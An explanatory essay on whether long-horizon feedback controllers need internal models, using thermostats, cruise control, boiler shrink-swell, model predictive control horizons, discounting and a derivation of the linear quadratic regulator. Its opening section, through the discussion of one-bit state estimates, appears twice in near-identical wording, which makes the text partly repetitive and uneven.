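# Do long-horizon controllers need internal models of their environment?

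## What is a feedback controller, and what would count as a model inside it?

A feedback controller is a system that measures some quantity and acts to keep it near a preferred value. Examples include thermostats, cruise controls and the mechanisms that keep a mammal's body temperature steady. Control theorists, who study such systems, have long argued about how much knowledge of the controlled system a controller must contain. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Many people find this obviously right. Others point to the thermostat, which holds a room at 20 °C with no visible model of anything.

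Part of the difficulty is the word "model". *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that critics have complained that the 1970 theorem defines both "model" and "goodness" too loosely. The argument matters most for long-horizon controllers, which aim to keep errors small far into the future, not just to correct the current error. Such a controller seems to need to predict what will happen. Before asking whether it does, we need to know what controllers do and what would count as a model inside one.

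### The feedback loop

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* begins with a household furnace and its thermostat. The environment is everything the thermostat acts on or that disturbs it: the furnace, the house and the weather. Engineers call the part acted on the "plant". A sensor measures the air temperature. The setpoint is the temperature chosen on the dial, and the deviation is the difference between the setpoint and the measured temperature. The action is to open or close the furnace's gas valve. Heat leaking out through the walls and roof is a disturbance, meaning an influence on the temperature that the thermostat does not control.

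In the chapter's example, it is 50 °F outside and the setpoint is 55 °F until 6 a.m., when it rises to 65 °F. The furnace then runs until the room is slightly warmer than 65 °F and shuts off. The house cools slowly, and the furnace starts again when the room is slightly below 65 °F. In this feedback loop, the action changes the temperature, which changes the measurement, which changes the next action.

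The thermostat measures only the air temperature at its spot on the wall. Wind and open doors affect it only by changing that temperature. This is enough for most purposes, but it fails when the temperature at the thermostat doesn't represent the rest of the house. If the thermostat is in a living room with a lit fire, for example, the furnace stays off while the study gets cold.

Almost all domestic thermostats use on-off control, which turns the heat either fully on or fully off, according to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*. The designer sets the turn-on and turn-off temperatures slightly apart, say at 19.5 and 20.5 °C, so that sensor noise does not make the switch flip rapidly on and off. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. In Exeter's example, an oven, the temperature swings more widely than the gap because the heating element stores a lot of heat and keeps releasing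 it after the power is off.

Proportional control is gentler. The heater's power is the deviation multiplied by a fixed number, the gain:

power = gain × (setpoint − temperature)

Suppose a house loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, the outside temperature is 5 °C, and the setpoint is 20 °C. With a gain of 400 watts per degree, the temperature settles at 17 °C, where the deviation is 3 degrees and the heater supplies the 1,200 watts that the house loses. A gain of 1,400 watts per degree brings it to 19 °C. No gain eliminates the deviation entirely, because at zero deviation the heater would get no power. A high gain can also make a system unstable. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) work through a system in which gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave lasting errors of 50%, 33% and 17% of the requested change, while a gain of 8 makes it unstable.

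This method is crude, but it works well even when the designer knows little about the system being controlled. The furnace chapter illustrates this with cruise control. Near 65 mph, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph to a car's speed and each 1% of uphill grade takes off 5 mph. An open-loop controller, meaning one that takes no reading of the result, sets the throttle to the desired speed divided by 10. On a 1% grade the car drops to 60 mph. A proportional controller that gives 10 degrees of throttle per mph of deviation runs about 0.6 mph slow on a level road, but the same hill slows it by only another 0.05 mph. If the car gains only 9 mph per degree of throttle, instead of the 10 the designer assumed, the open-loop car settles at 58.5 mph on a level road, and the feedback car at 64.3 instead of 64.4. The open-loop controller is accurate only if its factor of one tenth matches the car,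 whereas the feedback controller hardly depends on that match.

### Two meanings of accumulated error

Engineers usually remove the gap that proportional control leaves by adding an integral term. The controller keeps a running total of the deviations and adds an action in proportion to that total. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* (2009) explains that in a cruise control, the total keeps growing for as long as the speed is even slightly off, so the correction grows too, until the error is gone.

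A long-horizon controller also has to do with accumulated error, but it is a different sum. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard form of the objective, the linear quadratic regulator. For a single controlled quantity it comes to this: choose the policy (the rule that turns what the controller has observed into an action) that minimises the expected value of

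q × deviation² + r × action²

added up over every step from now to the horizon. The constants q and r set how much a deviation matters against the effort of correcting it.

The integral controller stores a total calculated from the past and acts on it. The long-horizon total covers the future, so nobody can measure it when the controller acts. It is used to rank policies, and the machine that runs the winning policy may not contain it.

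Another difference is that errors in opposite directions cancel in the integral controller's running total but not in the long-horizon objective, which adds up their squares. If a room has a setpoint of 20 °C and four hourly readings of 18, 19, 21 and 22, the errors (setpoint minus reading) add up to 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0, the same total as if the room had stayed at 20 throughout. Their squares add up to 10. American Scientist illustrates the cancellation with a car that falls short of 60 on the way up a hill and makes up for it by doing 80 on the way down.

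Most controllers that use accumulated error add up past errors without predicting future ones. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4% of the controllers were proportional-integral. They point out that this type of controller does not predict the system's future state.

### Five things called a model

Zhu, writing about AI agents, finds the term "world model" still ambiguous and reports that it can be used so broadly that any action policy counts as implicitly containing one. The argument about controllers has the same problem, because "internal model" is used for at least five different things. The thermostat is a good example to test them on.

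The weakest sense of "model" is a correlated state, meaning that something in the controller varies with something in the environment. We can test for this by recording both and checking whether knowing the controller's state improves our guess about the environment's. The mutual information between them measures that improvement in bits. A thermostat has a correlated state because its sensor reading follows the air temperature. If a room is above the setpoint half the time and below it the other half, the position of a simple on-off switch can carry one bit of information about the room. But a thermometer has the same correlated state and controls nothing, so having a model in this sense cannot explain control.

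Researchers who look for models inside neural networks have met the same problem of a definition that is too easy to satisfy, and have tightened the test. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires that some simple function, typically a linear one, can read a simplified picture of the world off the network's internal activity. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read the same picture off the raw input, and as causal only if changing the internal activity changes the output to match. The paper illustrates such a change with an earlier experiment on a network trained on Amazon reviews, where a single neuron tracked the sentiment of the text. The network wrote negative continuations when the experimenters fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The thermostat's reading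 would pass the causal test, since warming the sensor with a candle turns the furnace off, but it would fail the learned test because the reading is the input.

A state estimate is more demanding. It is a stored summary of the environment's present condition, including parts that the current measurement does not reveal. The classical example is the Kalman filter, which at each step carries the previous estimate forward using the known effects of the last action, then corrects the result with the new measurement. A test for a state estimate is to give the controller the same present measurement after two different histories and check whether something inside it differs in the way the hidden condition does.

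The heat stored in Exeter's oven element is a hidden condition of this kind. A controller that kept track of it could cut the power early and avoid the overshoot. An on-off thermostat does not do this, but its switch does hold some information about the heater. With thresholds at 19.5 and 20.5 °C, the switch can be on or off at 20 °C, depending on which threshold the temperature touched last, and if it is on, the heater is probably hot. The next action depends on this one bit of memory, so it could reasonably be called a one-bit state estimate, though it cannot distinguish a heater that has run for two minutes from one that has run for twenty.

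## What is a feedback controller, and what would count as a model inside it?

A feedback controller is a system that measures some quantity and acts to keep it near a preferred value. Examples include thermostats, cruise controls and the mechanisms that keep a mammal's body temperature steady. Researchers in control theory, the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies such systems, have long argued about how much knowledge a controller must contain about what it controls. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Many people find this obviously right, while others point to the thermostat, which holds a room at 20 °C with no visible model.

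The disagreement is partly about the word "model". *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes critics' complaints that the 1970 theorem defines both "model" and "goodness" too loosely. The argument matters most for long-horizon controllers, which aim to keep errors small over a long period, not just to correct the current error. Such controllers seem to need to predict what will happen. To judge whether they do, we first need to know what a controller does and what would count as a model inside it.

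### The feedback loop

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* begins with a household furnace and its thermostat. The furnace, the house and the weather make up the environment, which is everything that the thermostat acts on or that disturbs it. Engineers call the part it acts on the "plant". A sensor measures the air temperature. The setpoint is the temperature chosen on the dial, and the deviation is the difference between the setpoint and the measured temperature. The action is to open or close the furnace's gas valve. Heat leaking through the walls and roof is a disturbance, an influence on the temperature that the thermostat does not control.

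In the chapter's example, it is 50 °F outside and the setpoint rises from 55 °F to 65 °F at 6 a.m. The furnace burns until the room is slightly warmer than 65 °F, then shuts off. The house cools slowly, and the furnace lights again when the room is slightly below 65 °F. This is a feedback loop because the action changes the temperature, which changes the measurement, which in turn changes the action.

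The thermostat measures only the air temperature at its spot on the wall. It has no sensor for wind or open doors, so it responds to them only when they change that temperature. This is enough for most purposes, but it fails when the temperature at the thermostat differs from that in the rooms people are using. If the thermostat is in a living room with a fire burning, the furnace stays off even when someone in the study is cold.

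Almost all domestic thermostats use on-off control, which turns the heat either fully on or fully off, according to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*. The designer sets the turn-on and turn-off temperatures slightly apart, say at 19.5 and 20.5 °C, so that sensor noise does not flip the switch rapidly on and off. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. In Exeter's example of an oven, the temperature swings more widely than the gap because the heating element stores a lot of heat and keeps releasing it after the power is off.

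Proportional control is gentler. The heater's power is the deviation multiplied by a fixed number, the gain:

power = gain × (setpoint − temperature)

Suppose a house loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, the outside temperature is 5 °C, and the setpoint is 20 °C. With a gain of 400 watts per degree, the temperature settles at 17 °C, where the 3-degree deviation produces 1,200 watts of heating and the house loses 1,200 watts. A gain of 1,400 watts per degree brings it to 19 °C. No gain eliminates the deviation entirely, because the heater would get no power at zero deviation. A high gain can also make a system unstable. In an example from *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave lasting errors of 50%, 33% and 17% of the requested change, while a gain of 8 makes the system unstable.

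A controller this simple can still work well when its designer knows little about the system it controls. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* gives a cruise-control example in which, near 65 mph, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph to a car's speed and each 1% of uphill grade takes off 5 mph. An open-loop controller, which takes no reading of the result, sets the throttle to the desired speed divided by 10. On a 1% grade, the car slows to 60 mph. A proportional controller that gives 10 degrees of throttle per mph of deviation runs about 0.6 mph slow on a level road, but the same hill slows it by only another 0.05 mph. If each degree of throttle adds 9 mph instead of the expected 10, the open-loop car settles at 58.5 mph on a level road, and the feedback car at 64.3 instead of 64.4. The open-loop controller's accuracy depends on how closely its divisor of 10 matches the car's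 response, a match the feedback controller hardly needs.

### Two meanings of accumulated error

Engineers usually close the gap that proportional control leaves by adding an integral term. The controller keeps a running total of the deviations so far and adds an action proportional to that total. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* (2009) explains that in a cruise control, the total and the correction both keep growing as long as the speed is even slightly off.

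A long-horizon controller also has to do with accumulated error, but it is a different sum. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a standard form of the objective, the linear quadratic regulator. For a single controlled quantity it comes to this: choose the policy (the rule that turns what the controller has observed into an action) that minimises the expected value of

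q × deviation² + r × action²

added up over every step from now to the horizon. The constants q and r set how much a deviation matters against the effort of correcting it.

An integral controller stores a running total of past error and acts on it. The long-horizon total covers the future, so it can't be measured when the controller acts. It is used to rank policies, and the machine that runs the top-ranked policy may not contain it at all.

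Errors in opposite directions also cancel in an integral controller's running total, but not in the long-horizon objective, which adds up squared errors. If a room with a setpoint of 20 °C has four hourly readings of 18, 19, 21 and 22, the deviations (setpoint minus reading) sum to 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0, the same as if the room had stayed at 20 throughout. Their squares sum to 10. American Scientist gives the example of a car that cannot keep up 60 going uphill and makes up for it by doing 80 on the way down.

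Most controllers that use accumulated error, which is a sum of past errors, do not look ahead. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in the Chinese province of Guangdong, in which 94.4% of the controllers were proportional-integral. They point out that a controller of this type does not predict the system's future state.

### Five things called a model

Zhu, writing about AI agents, finds the term "world model" still ambiguous and allows that, on some views, even a bare policy implicitly contains one. The term "internal model" is also ambiguous in the argument about controllers, where it can refer to at least five different things. The thermostat is a good example to test them on.

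In the weakest sense, a model is a correlated state, meaning something in the controller that varies with something in the environment. We can test for one by recording both and checking whether knowing the controller's state improves a guess about the environment's. The size of the improvement is the mutual information between them, measured in bits. A thermostat has a model in this sense because its sensor reading follows the air temperature. If the room is above the setpoint half the time and below it half the time, even the position of an on-off switch without hysteresis carries one bit about the room. But a thermometer has the same correlated state and controls nothing, so having a model in this sense cannot explain control.

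Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a stricter test for the same problem in neural networks in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They require that some simple function, often a linear one, can recover a simplified description of the world from the network's internal activity. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could recover the same description from the raw input, and as causal only if changes in the description go with changes in the output. Their example is a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues on a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the sentiment of the text. The network wrote negative continuations when the experimenters fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. A thermostat's reading would pass the causal test, because warming the sensor with a hand turns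 the furnace off, but it would fail the learned test, because the reading is the input.

A stricter criterion is that the controller contains a state estimate, which is a stored summary of the environment's present condition, including parts that the current measurement does not reveal. The classic example is the Kalman filter. At each step, it predicts the present state from its previous estimate and the known effects of the last action, then corrects that prediction with the new measurement. Researchers can test for a state estimate by giving the controller the same present measurement after two histories that leave the environment in different hidden conditions, and checking whether something inside the controller differs to match.

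The heat stored in an oven's element is such a hidden condition. A controller that kept track of it could cut the power early and avoid the overshoot. An on-off thermostat does not do this, but it does have one bit of memory. With thresholds at 19.5 and 20.5 °C, its switch can be on or off at 20 °C, depending on which threshold the temperature touched last. If the switch is on, the heater is probably hot, so the bit carries some information about a hidden condition, and the thermostat's next action depends on it. It could be called a one-bit state estimate, though it cannot distinguish a heater that has run for two minutes from one that has run for twenty.

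A transition model gives the probability of each next state for each present state and action. A controller that has one contains the information needed to predict the results of actions, including actions it will never take, such as how warm a room at 18 °C will be after the furnace burns for ten minutes. Evidence of such a model would be a part of the controller from which one can read correct predictions without first knowing what the controller is for. If the controller learns, one can also change how the environment responds, keep the goal the same, and check whether that part changes to match. Good performance does not show that a controller has a model. As Li and colleagues observe, a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would not be useful to say that the program has a model of the game.

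The thermostat fails this test, because nothing inside it changes when it is moved from a small flat to a draughty hall. It does have a rule that suits its surroundings, since "on when cold" works wherever "on" makes the room warmer. If the same device were wired to an air conditioner, the rule would make the room colder and colder. Someone who knew the thermostat's purpose, and knew that it worked, could deduce from the rule that the furnace heats the room. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes an environment's dynamics as sometimes present "in disguise" in the policy of a stimulus-response system, and perhaps this is a very small case of it. But the deduction depends on knowing the thermostat's purpose, which comes from outside the device.

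Prediction alone is also not enough to count as a model. Some industrial controllers add a derivative term, which forecasts the deviation by extending its recent trend in a straight line. The forecast is the same whatever the controller does next, so it doesn't help in choosing between actions.

A queried model is a transition model that the controller uses to compare actions before taking one. In model predictive control, for example, the controller simulates possible action sequences, takes the first action of the best one, and repeats the calculation at the next step. The decisive test is to make the model wrong and see whether the controller acts differently before any measurement has changed. If a rise to 65 °F is scheduled for 6 a.m. and the model is altered so that the furnace gives only half its real heat, a model predictive controller will light the furnace earlier. A controller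 can have a transition model and fail this test. In a classical design that Zhu describes, a Kalman filter uses a transition model to estimate the state, and the controller then multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain. Neither this design nor an ordinary thermostat compares possible actions.

The claim that thermostats have no models is about simple thermostats. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier (1996) built a more sophisticated one, the Neurothermostat, for a house with more than 75 sensors. They treated heating as an optimal control problem, and the thermostat learned patterns in the occupants' schedules and comfort preferences.

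The last sense is the designer's model, which need not be in the device. A furnace must produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day of the year, so whoever chose the furnace needed some estimate of that loss, but the thermostat does not store it. Evidence for a designer's model lies in notebooks, simulations and the engineer's head. If one engineer simulates the house and another adjusts the settings by trial and error, and both end up with the same circuit, they have made the same controller. The design history explains why the circuit suits the house, but it is not part of the running controller.

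A still broader usage counts any model that an observer can attribute to the controller. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. They test the idea on a doorstop, which has no moving parts and only one state. An observer can still credit it with a belief that never changes, roughly that the door is somewhere in the range where it will stay open. They call such a model trivial and do not think anyone need take it seriously. On this usage every successful regulator has a model, and the remaining question is how far the attributed beliefs change with what the controller measures.

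### Stating the question

A plain thermostat, then, has a state that correlates with its environment, a state estimate of at most one bit, no transition model, and nothing that can be queried. It works partly because its designer used a model. This doesn't show whether long-horizon controllers need internal models, because a thermostat's task tolerates error and doesn't require it to minimise anything.

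The question "Do long-horizon controllers need internal models?" can be answered only after specifying the sense of "model", the objective and the environment. The objective may be to hold one fixed setpoint or to reach many different goals, and it may require minimizing accumulated deviation exactly or only keeping it tolerably low. The sensors may observe all of the environment or only part of it, and the environment's dynamics may stay fixed or change while the controller runs. For each combination, the question is whether every controller that does well must contain a state estimate, a transition model or a model that it queries, or whether a designer could do all the modelling beforehand and give the controller only a rule.

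## How does minimising accumulated deviation differ from correcting the present error?

The simplest thermostats follow a fixed rule and minimise nothing. To compare correcting the present error with minimising accumulated deviation, we need to write both as objectives. No action can change a deviation that has already happened, so the closest thing to correcting the present error is to make the next deviation as small as possible. If e(t) is the deviation at time t, a myopic controller chooses its action at time t to minimise

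e(t+1)²

A long-horizon controller with a horizon of N steps minimises

e(t+1)² + e(t+2)² + … + e(t+N)²

Many versions have no fixed end. They multiply each later term by another factor of γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1:

e(t+1)² + γ e(t+2)² + γ² e(t+3)² + …

With γ = 0, only the next step counts, and with γ = 1, all steps count equally. With γ = 0.9, the weights add up to 10, so the sum behaves roughly like one with a 10-step horizon, although every deviation keeps some weight. Engineers usually add a penalty on control effort to all these formulas, as in the linear quadratic regulator.

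The textbook page *Planning Horizon*, from Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, calls an agent that looks one step ahead "greedy or myopic". It gives keeping a legged robot stable as an example of an infinite-horizon task, because the robot can fall over at any time, so the job never ends.

Minimising accumulated deviation often requires the same action as correcting the present error. If a controller can bring the deviation to zero at every step, whatever it did before, then doing so minimises each deviation and therefore their sum. The two objectives require different actions when the current action changes how small later deviations can be.

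### Cooling a room before a party

One example comes from an online argument about whether a thermostat would benefit from having a model. A crowded party is about to warm a room by 10 degrees. The room has a heater but no cooling, so once the guests arrive, the thermostat can only keep the heater off. Before they arrive, it can let the room cool below the setpoint.

Count one deviation before the party and one during it. If the thermostat does nothing in advance, the total is 0² + 10² = 100. If it lets the room cool by 2 degrees, and the room stays 2 degrees cooler than it would have been, the total is 2² + 8² = 68. In general, cooling by p degrees costs

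p² + (10 − p)²

which is lowest at p = 5, where the total is 50.

A thermostat can reduce its total squared deviation by cooling the room before a party, because squaring gives large deviations disproportionate weight. The first degree of cooling adds 1 to the total but reduces the party's contribution by 19, from 100 to 81. A sixth degree would add 11 and remove only 9, so the thermostat should stop at 5. This was the reply to one participant in the argument, who thought that a thermostat needs only a bimetallic strip and a pair of contacts, and asked what anyone could gain by controlling worse now.

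This answers the objection only if one accepts the squared penalty. If the penalty were the size of the deviation, cooling in advance by any amount from 0 to 10 degrees would give the same total of 10, so it would gain nothing. The sceptic also doubted that half a dozen visitors would warm a room. If the guests add only 1 degree, the best plan is to cool by half a degree, which few people would notice. The person who proposed the example agreed that nobody should build such a thermostat. The example still shows that a controller can be right to create a deviation on purpose, which a rule for shrinking the next deviation would never produce.

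To find the figure of 5 degrees, the controller (or its designer) needs several facts. One is that a party is coming, and when. Another is that it will add 10 degrees. A third is that the room has no cooling, since an air conditioner could remove the heat as it arrived. The last is how much of the pre-cooling will survive until the guests come. If only half survives, the total becomes

p² + (10 − p/2)²

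and the best choice is 4 degrees, for a total of 80.

Some of these facts matter more than others. If a thermostat cools by 5 degrees because it wrongly assumes all the cooling will last, and only half does, the total is 81.25, barely worse than the minimum of 80. If none of the cooling lasts, the total is 125, and doing nothing would have been better. If the hosts cancel the party and the heater then restores the temperature, the wasted cooling adds 25 to the total.

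A controller cannot learn any of these facts from the present deviation, which is zero on the afternoon of a party, as on any other afternoon. It has to get the information from somewhere else, such as a calendar, a sensor or past experience. The Neurothermostat, the learning thermostat described earlier, used two predictive models that correspond closely to these facts. Mozer and colleagues explain that its decisions took effect after a delay, so it had to anticipate heating demand using a model of when people would be at home and a model of how the house and furnace would respond.

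### When the next step points the wrong way

In the party example, the myopic thermostat does worse than it could, but it does not break down. In other systems, myopia makes control fail completely. Consider a system whose output y depends on the last two inputs u:

y(t+1) = u(t) − 2u(t−1)

The setpoint is 1, and the input starts at zero and can take any value from −10 to 10. An increase in the input raises the output by the same amount at the next step, then lowers it by twice that amount one step later. A constant input of u therefore produces an output of −u in the long run. Holding the output at 1 requires an input of −1, which at first pushes the output down.

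The myopic controller picks the input that brings the next output closest to 1. That input is 1 + 2u(t−1), capped at 10.

| Step | Myopic input | Resulting output | Output if the input is always −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | −4 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| 6 onwards | 10 | −10 | 1 |

For three steps the myopic controller keeps the output on target by cancelling the after-effect of each input with a larger one. At the fourth step the input reaches its limit, and from the fifth step the output is stuck at −10, with a squared deviation of 121 per step. The controller keeps the input at the limit because reducing it would make the next output even lower. Holding the input at −1 from the start instead gives a squared deviation of 4 at the first step and zero afterwards.

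The myopic inputs 1, 3 and 7 equal the correct input, −1, plus 2, 4 and 8. The added part doesn't affect the output because it doubles at every step, which makes its contribution, u(t) − 2u(t−1), zero. So the input can grow dangerously large while the output stays exactly at the setpoint. Engineers call the growth factor of such a hidden input pattern, here 2, a zero of the system. A system is nonminimum phase if it has a zero that makes the hidden pattern grow instead of fade.

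The myopic controller fails even though it calculates each input from the correct equation and predicts the next step exactly. A much simpler integral controller, with its usual sign reversed, does well on the same system without predicting anything. At each step it lowers the input by a quarter of the output's shortfall from 1, and it settles at the setpoint with a total squared deviation of about 3.4. Holding the input at −1 gives a higher total of 4. The lowest possible total is 3, which comes from halving the input's distance from −1 at every step. The integral controller succeeds because its sign is reversed, and whoever chose that sign had to know that the system's long-run response is opposite to its immediate one.

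### Inverse response in real systems

Engineers call this behaviour inverse response because the output first moves away from its final value. Hoagg and Bernstein (2007), in *Nonminimum-phase zeros*, describe it as an initial growth of the error. Maciejowski's (2017) examples include an aircraft pitching up to climb, the electrical response of a nerve fibre, and a country devaluing its currency to improve its balance of payments.

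Steam boilers are a well-studied industrial case. Many have a drum that holds water with steam above it, and a controller adds feedwater to keep the water level steady. The water contains steam bubbles, which take up room. Control Global's *Taming the Shrink-Swell Dragon* explains that a sudden increase in feedwater can collapse some of these bubbles, so the measured level falls even though the drum holds more water. The effect is worst at low power, when the feedwater is much colder than the steam. A controller that responds to the falling level by adding more water makes the same kind of mistake as the myopic controller above.

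Changes in steam demand also cause a controller that measures only the level to move the feedwater valve the wrong way at first. When an operator opens the steam valve, the pressure drops and the bubbles expand, so the level rises just as the boiler begins to lose water faster, according to Åström and Bell (2000), in *Drum-boiler dynamics*.

Boiler engineers want a high gain because too much water can carry liquid into the steam system and too little can leave the boiler tubes short of water. But The Chemical Engineer's *Practical Process Control Part 11* warns that this shrinking and swelling can force them to set the gain well below the value they want. Åström and Bell cite a 1995 report that attributed about 30% of emergency shutdowns at French pressurised-water nuclear plants to poor control of the water level. They add that the inverse response changes significantly with operating conditions,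 so a rule tuned for full power may not suit the same boiler at low power.

### How long does the horizon need to be?

A myopic controller has a horizon of one step, and lengthening the horizon moves it towards the infinite-horizon optimum. How quickly it approaches that optimum depends on the system.

Planning one or two steps ahead is sometimes nearly as good as planning over an infinite horizon. Suppose each action shifts the deviation by exactly its own size, and the penalty at each step is deviation² + action². The best action removes 50% of the deviation with a horizon of one step, 60% with two, 61.5% with three, and 61.8% with an infinite horizon. In this example, the long-horizon controller differs from the one-step controller only in having a slightly higher gain. Starting from a deviation of 1, the one-step controller gives a total penalty of 0.667, against a minimum of 0.618.

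The wrong-way system needs a longer horizon. Suppose a model predictive controller, which plans afresh after every action, minimises the squared deviations over the next N steps. The output then settles at these values:

| Horizon (steps) | Output in the long run (setpoint 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −10 |
| 2 | −6.33 |
| 3 | −3 |
| 4 | −1.05 |
| 5 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.97 |

For long horizons, each extra step roughly halves the remaining error. The short-horizon controllers fail because their plans ignore what happens after the last step. With a horizon of four, the controller ends up repeating the same plan, in which the output is −1.05 at the next step and then rises to −0.02, 0.49 and 0.74. It carries out only the first step of the plan each time, so the rise never happens. The planned inputs also get larger towards the end, and they would do their damage just after the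 horizon ends.

Without the limits on the input, no finite horizon would work. The inputs 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on give zero deviation at every step that is counted, so any finite plan would begin with them, and the controller would keep increasing the input forever. Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control*, prove a related result for a class of nonminimum-phase systems. For any fixed horizon, the controller fails to stabilise the system if the penalty on effort is small enough. For systems without inverse response, they prove that reducing the penalty allows a shorter horizon.

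A controller like this can destabilise a system that would have settled by itself. In an example from Westenbroek and colleagues, two linked quantities both decay if left alone, but only the first counts in the objective. Holding the first at zero makes the second grow exponentially. A short-horizon controller with only a small penalty on effort pushes the first quantity towards zero and starts that growth, which affects the objective only later, if at all.

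The same paper tests whether the difficulty carries over to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. The task was to stabilise a simulated robot arm joined to its motor by a frictionless spring. The algorithm quickly learned to do this when the objective penalised the arm's angle, which produces no inverse response, and put only a small penalty on effort. When the objective penalised the motor's angle instead, the algorithm had trouble with every effort penalty the researchers tried, even after 300,000 samples. This is a small experiment with one algorithm, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to controllers that plan with an explicit model.

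Predictive control with too short a horizon can also destabilise a system that is stable without any control. *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost* (Köhler and Allgöwer, 2021) shows this in a standard test case with four water tanks, in which each pump feeds one lower tank directly and another through an upper tank. The objective gives the levels in the upper tanks only a hundredth of the weight of those in the lower tanks, so water in an upper tank adds little to the objective until it drains into the lower one.

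With time steps of 3 seconds, a simple proof of stability for the tanks requires a horizon of more than 600 steps, or half an hour. A refined method reduces this to 132 steps. These horizons are sufficient for a proof, but shorter ones may well work in practice. Köhler and Allgöwer's own method plans 5 steps freely, then adds the predicted cost of following a simple fixed rule for another 25, which is enough to prove stability with a total of 30 steps, or 90 seconds.

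Their method is one way to account for what happens after a short plan ends. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) describes the usual way, which is to add a penalty on the final state that approximates the penalties that would accumulate afterwards, and to require the plan to end somewhere safe. In the wrong-way example, we could require every plan to end with an input of −1, which holds the output at the setpoint. Even a controller with a horizon of one step would then apply −1 immediately and succeed. The controller doesn't need a longer forecast, but someone must work out in advance which final inputs are safe.

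Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer report that a controller that is stable with one horizon can become unstable with a longer one. However, the controller is always stable beyond some horizon length if, from every state, the lowest achievable total penalty over any horizon is at most some fixed multiple of the smallest penalty possible at the present step. Under the same condition, its total cost approaches the infinite-horizon minimum as the horizon grows.

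### What discounting does

Discounting shortens the horizon gradually instead of cutting it off. In the party example, multiplying the penalty for deviation during the party by γ makes the best amount of pre-cooling 10γ/(1 + γ) degrees. That is 5 when γ is 1, 2 when γ is 0.25, and 0 when γ is 0. Uncertainty has the same effect. If the party has a one-in-four chance of happening, and the heater can restore the temperature if it doesn't, the best choice is again 2 degrees.

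Heavy discounting can also reverse the ranking of good and bad policies. In the wrong-way example, holding the input at −1 gives a discounted sum of 4 for any discount factor, because the only deviation comes at the first step. The myopic inputs give 18.25 with γ = 0.5 but only about 2.1 with γ = 0.3, so with the smaller γ the myopic policy ranks better even though it ends up stuck at −10.

A discounted sum of squared deviations can stay finite even if the deviation grows forever, provided that the deviation grows by a factor of less than 1/√γ per step, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that permits growth of about 5% per step. A policy can therefore achieve the lowest possible total while the deviation grows without bound. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) reports the same problem in continuous-time systems, where discounting the future too quickly makes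 the policy myopic and means that no stable solution exists.

*Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a controller that is optimal for its discounted objective but makes the system unstable. The system has two variables, and its deviations die out slowly without control. In the paper's version of the sum, γ already multiplies the next deviation, so at γ = 0 the best policy is to do nothing, and the system stays stable. For discount factors from 0.02 to 0.12, the optimal controller acts strongly enough to destabilise the system, but above 0.12 it keeps the system stable. These discount factors are extreme, and the paper notes that stability is guaranteed when γ is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the system, so the designer needs to know something about how the system behaves to choose a safe discount factor.

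## Can a controller be optimal over the long run with no model inside it?

A controller with no internal model can be optimal over the long run, at least in a simple environment that doesn't change and that the controller can measure completely. The standard example is the linear quadratic regulator, the objective introduced earlier that adds up squared deviations and squared actions. The best long-horizon controller for this objective only multiplies the current deviation by a fixed number.

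Consider a water tank whose level stays where it is unless a pump adds or removes water. Let x be the number of centimetres by which the level exceeds its setpoint, u the number of litres the pump adds (negative when it removes water), and b the rise in centimetres per litre. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t)

and the controller should minimise the sum of x² + r·u² over all steps from now on, where r sets how much pumping matters.

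### Deriving the best rule

The smallest achievable total from a starting deviation of x has the form p·x² for some number p, because doubling the starting deviation and every action multiplies all the penalties by four. It must also satisfy

p·x² = minimum over u of [x² + r·u² + p·(x + b·u)²]

since the best total consists of the penalty at this step plus the best total from wherever the level goes next. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the best action:

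u = −[p·b / (r + p·b²)]·x

Putting this action back into the equation gives

p = 1 + p·r / (r + p·b²)

which engineers call the Riccati equation. With b = 1 and r = 1, it becomes p = 1 + p/(1 + p), or p² = p + 1. The positive solution is p = 1.618, so the best rule is u = −0.618x.

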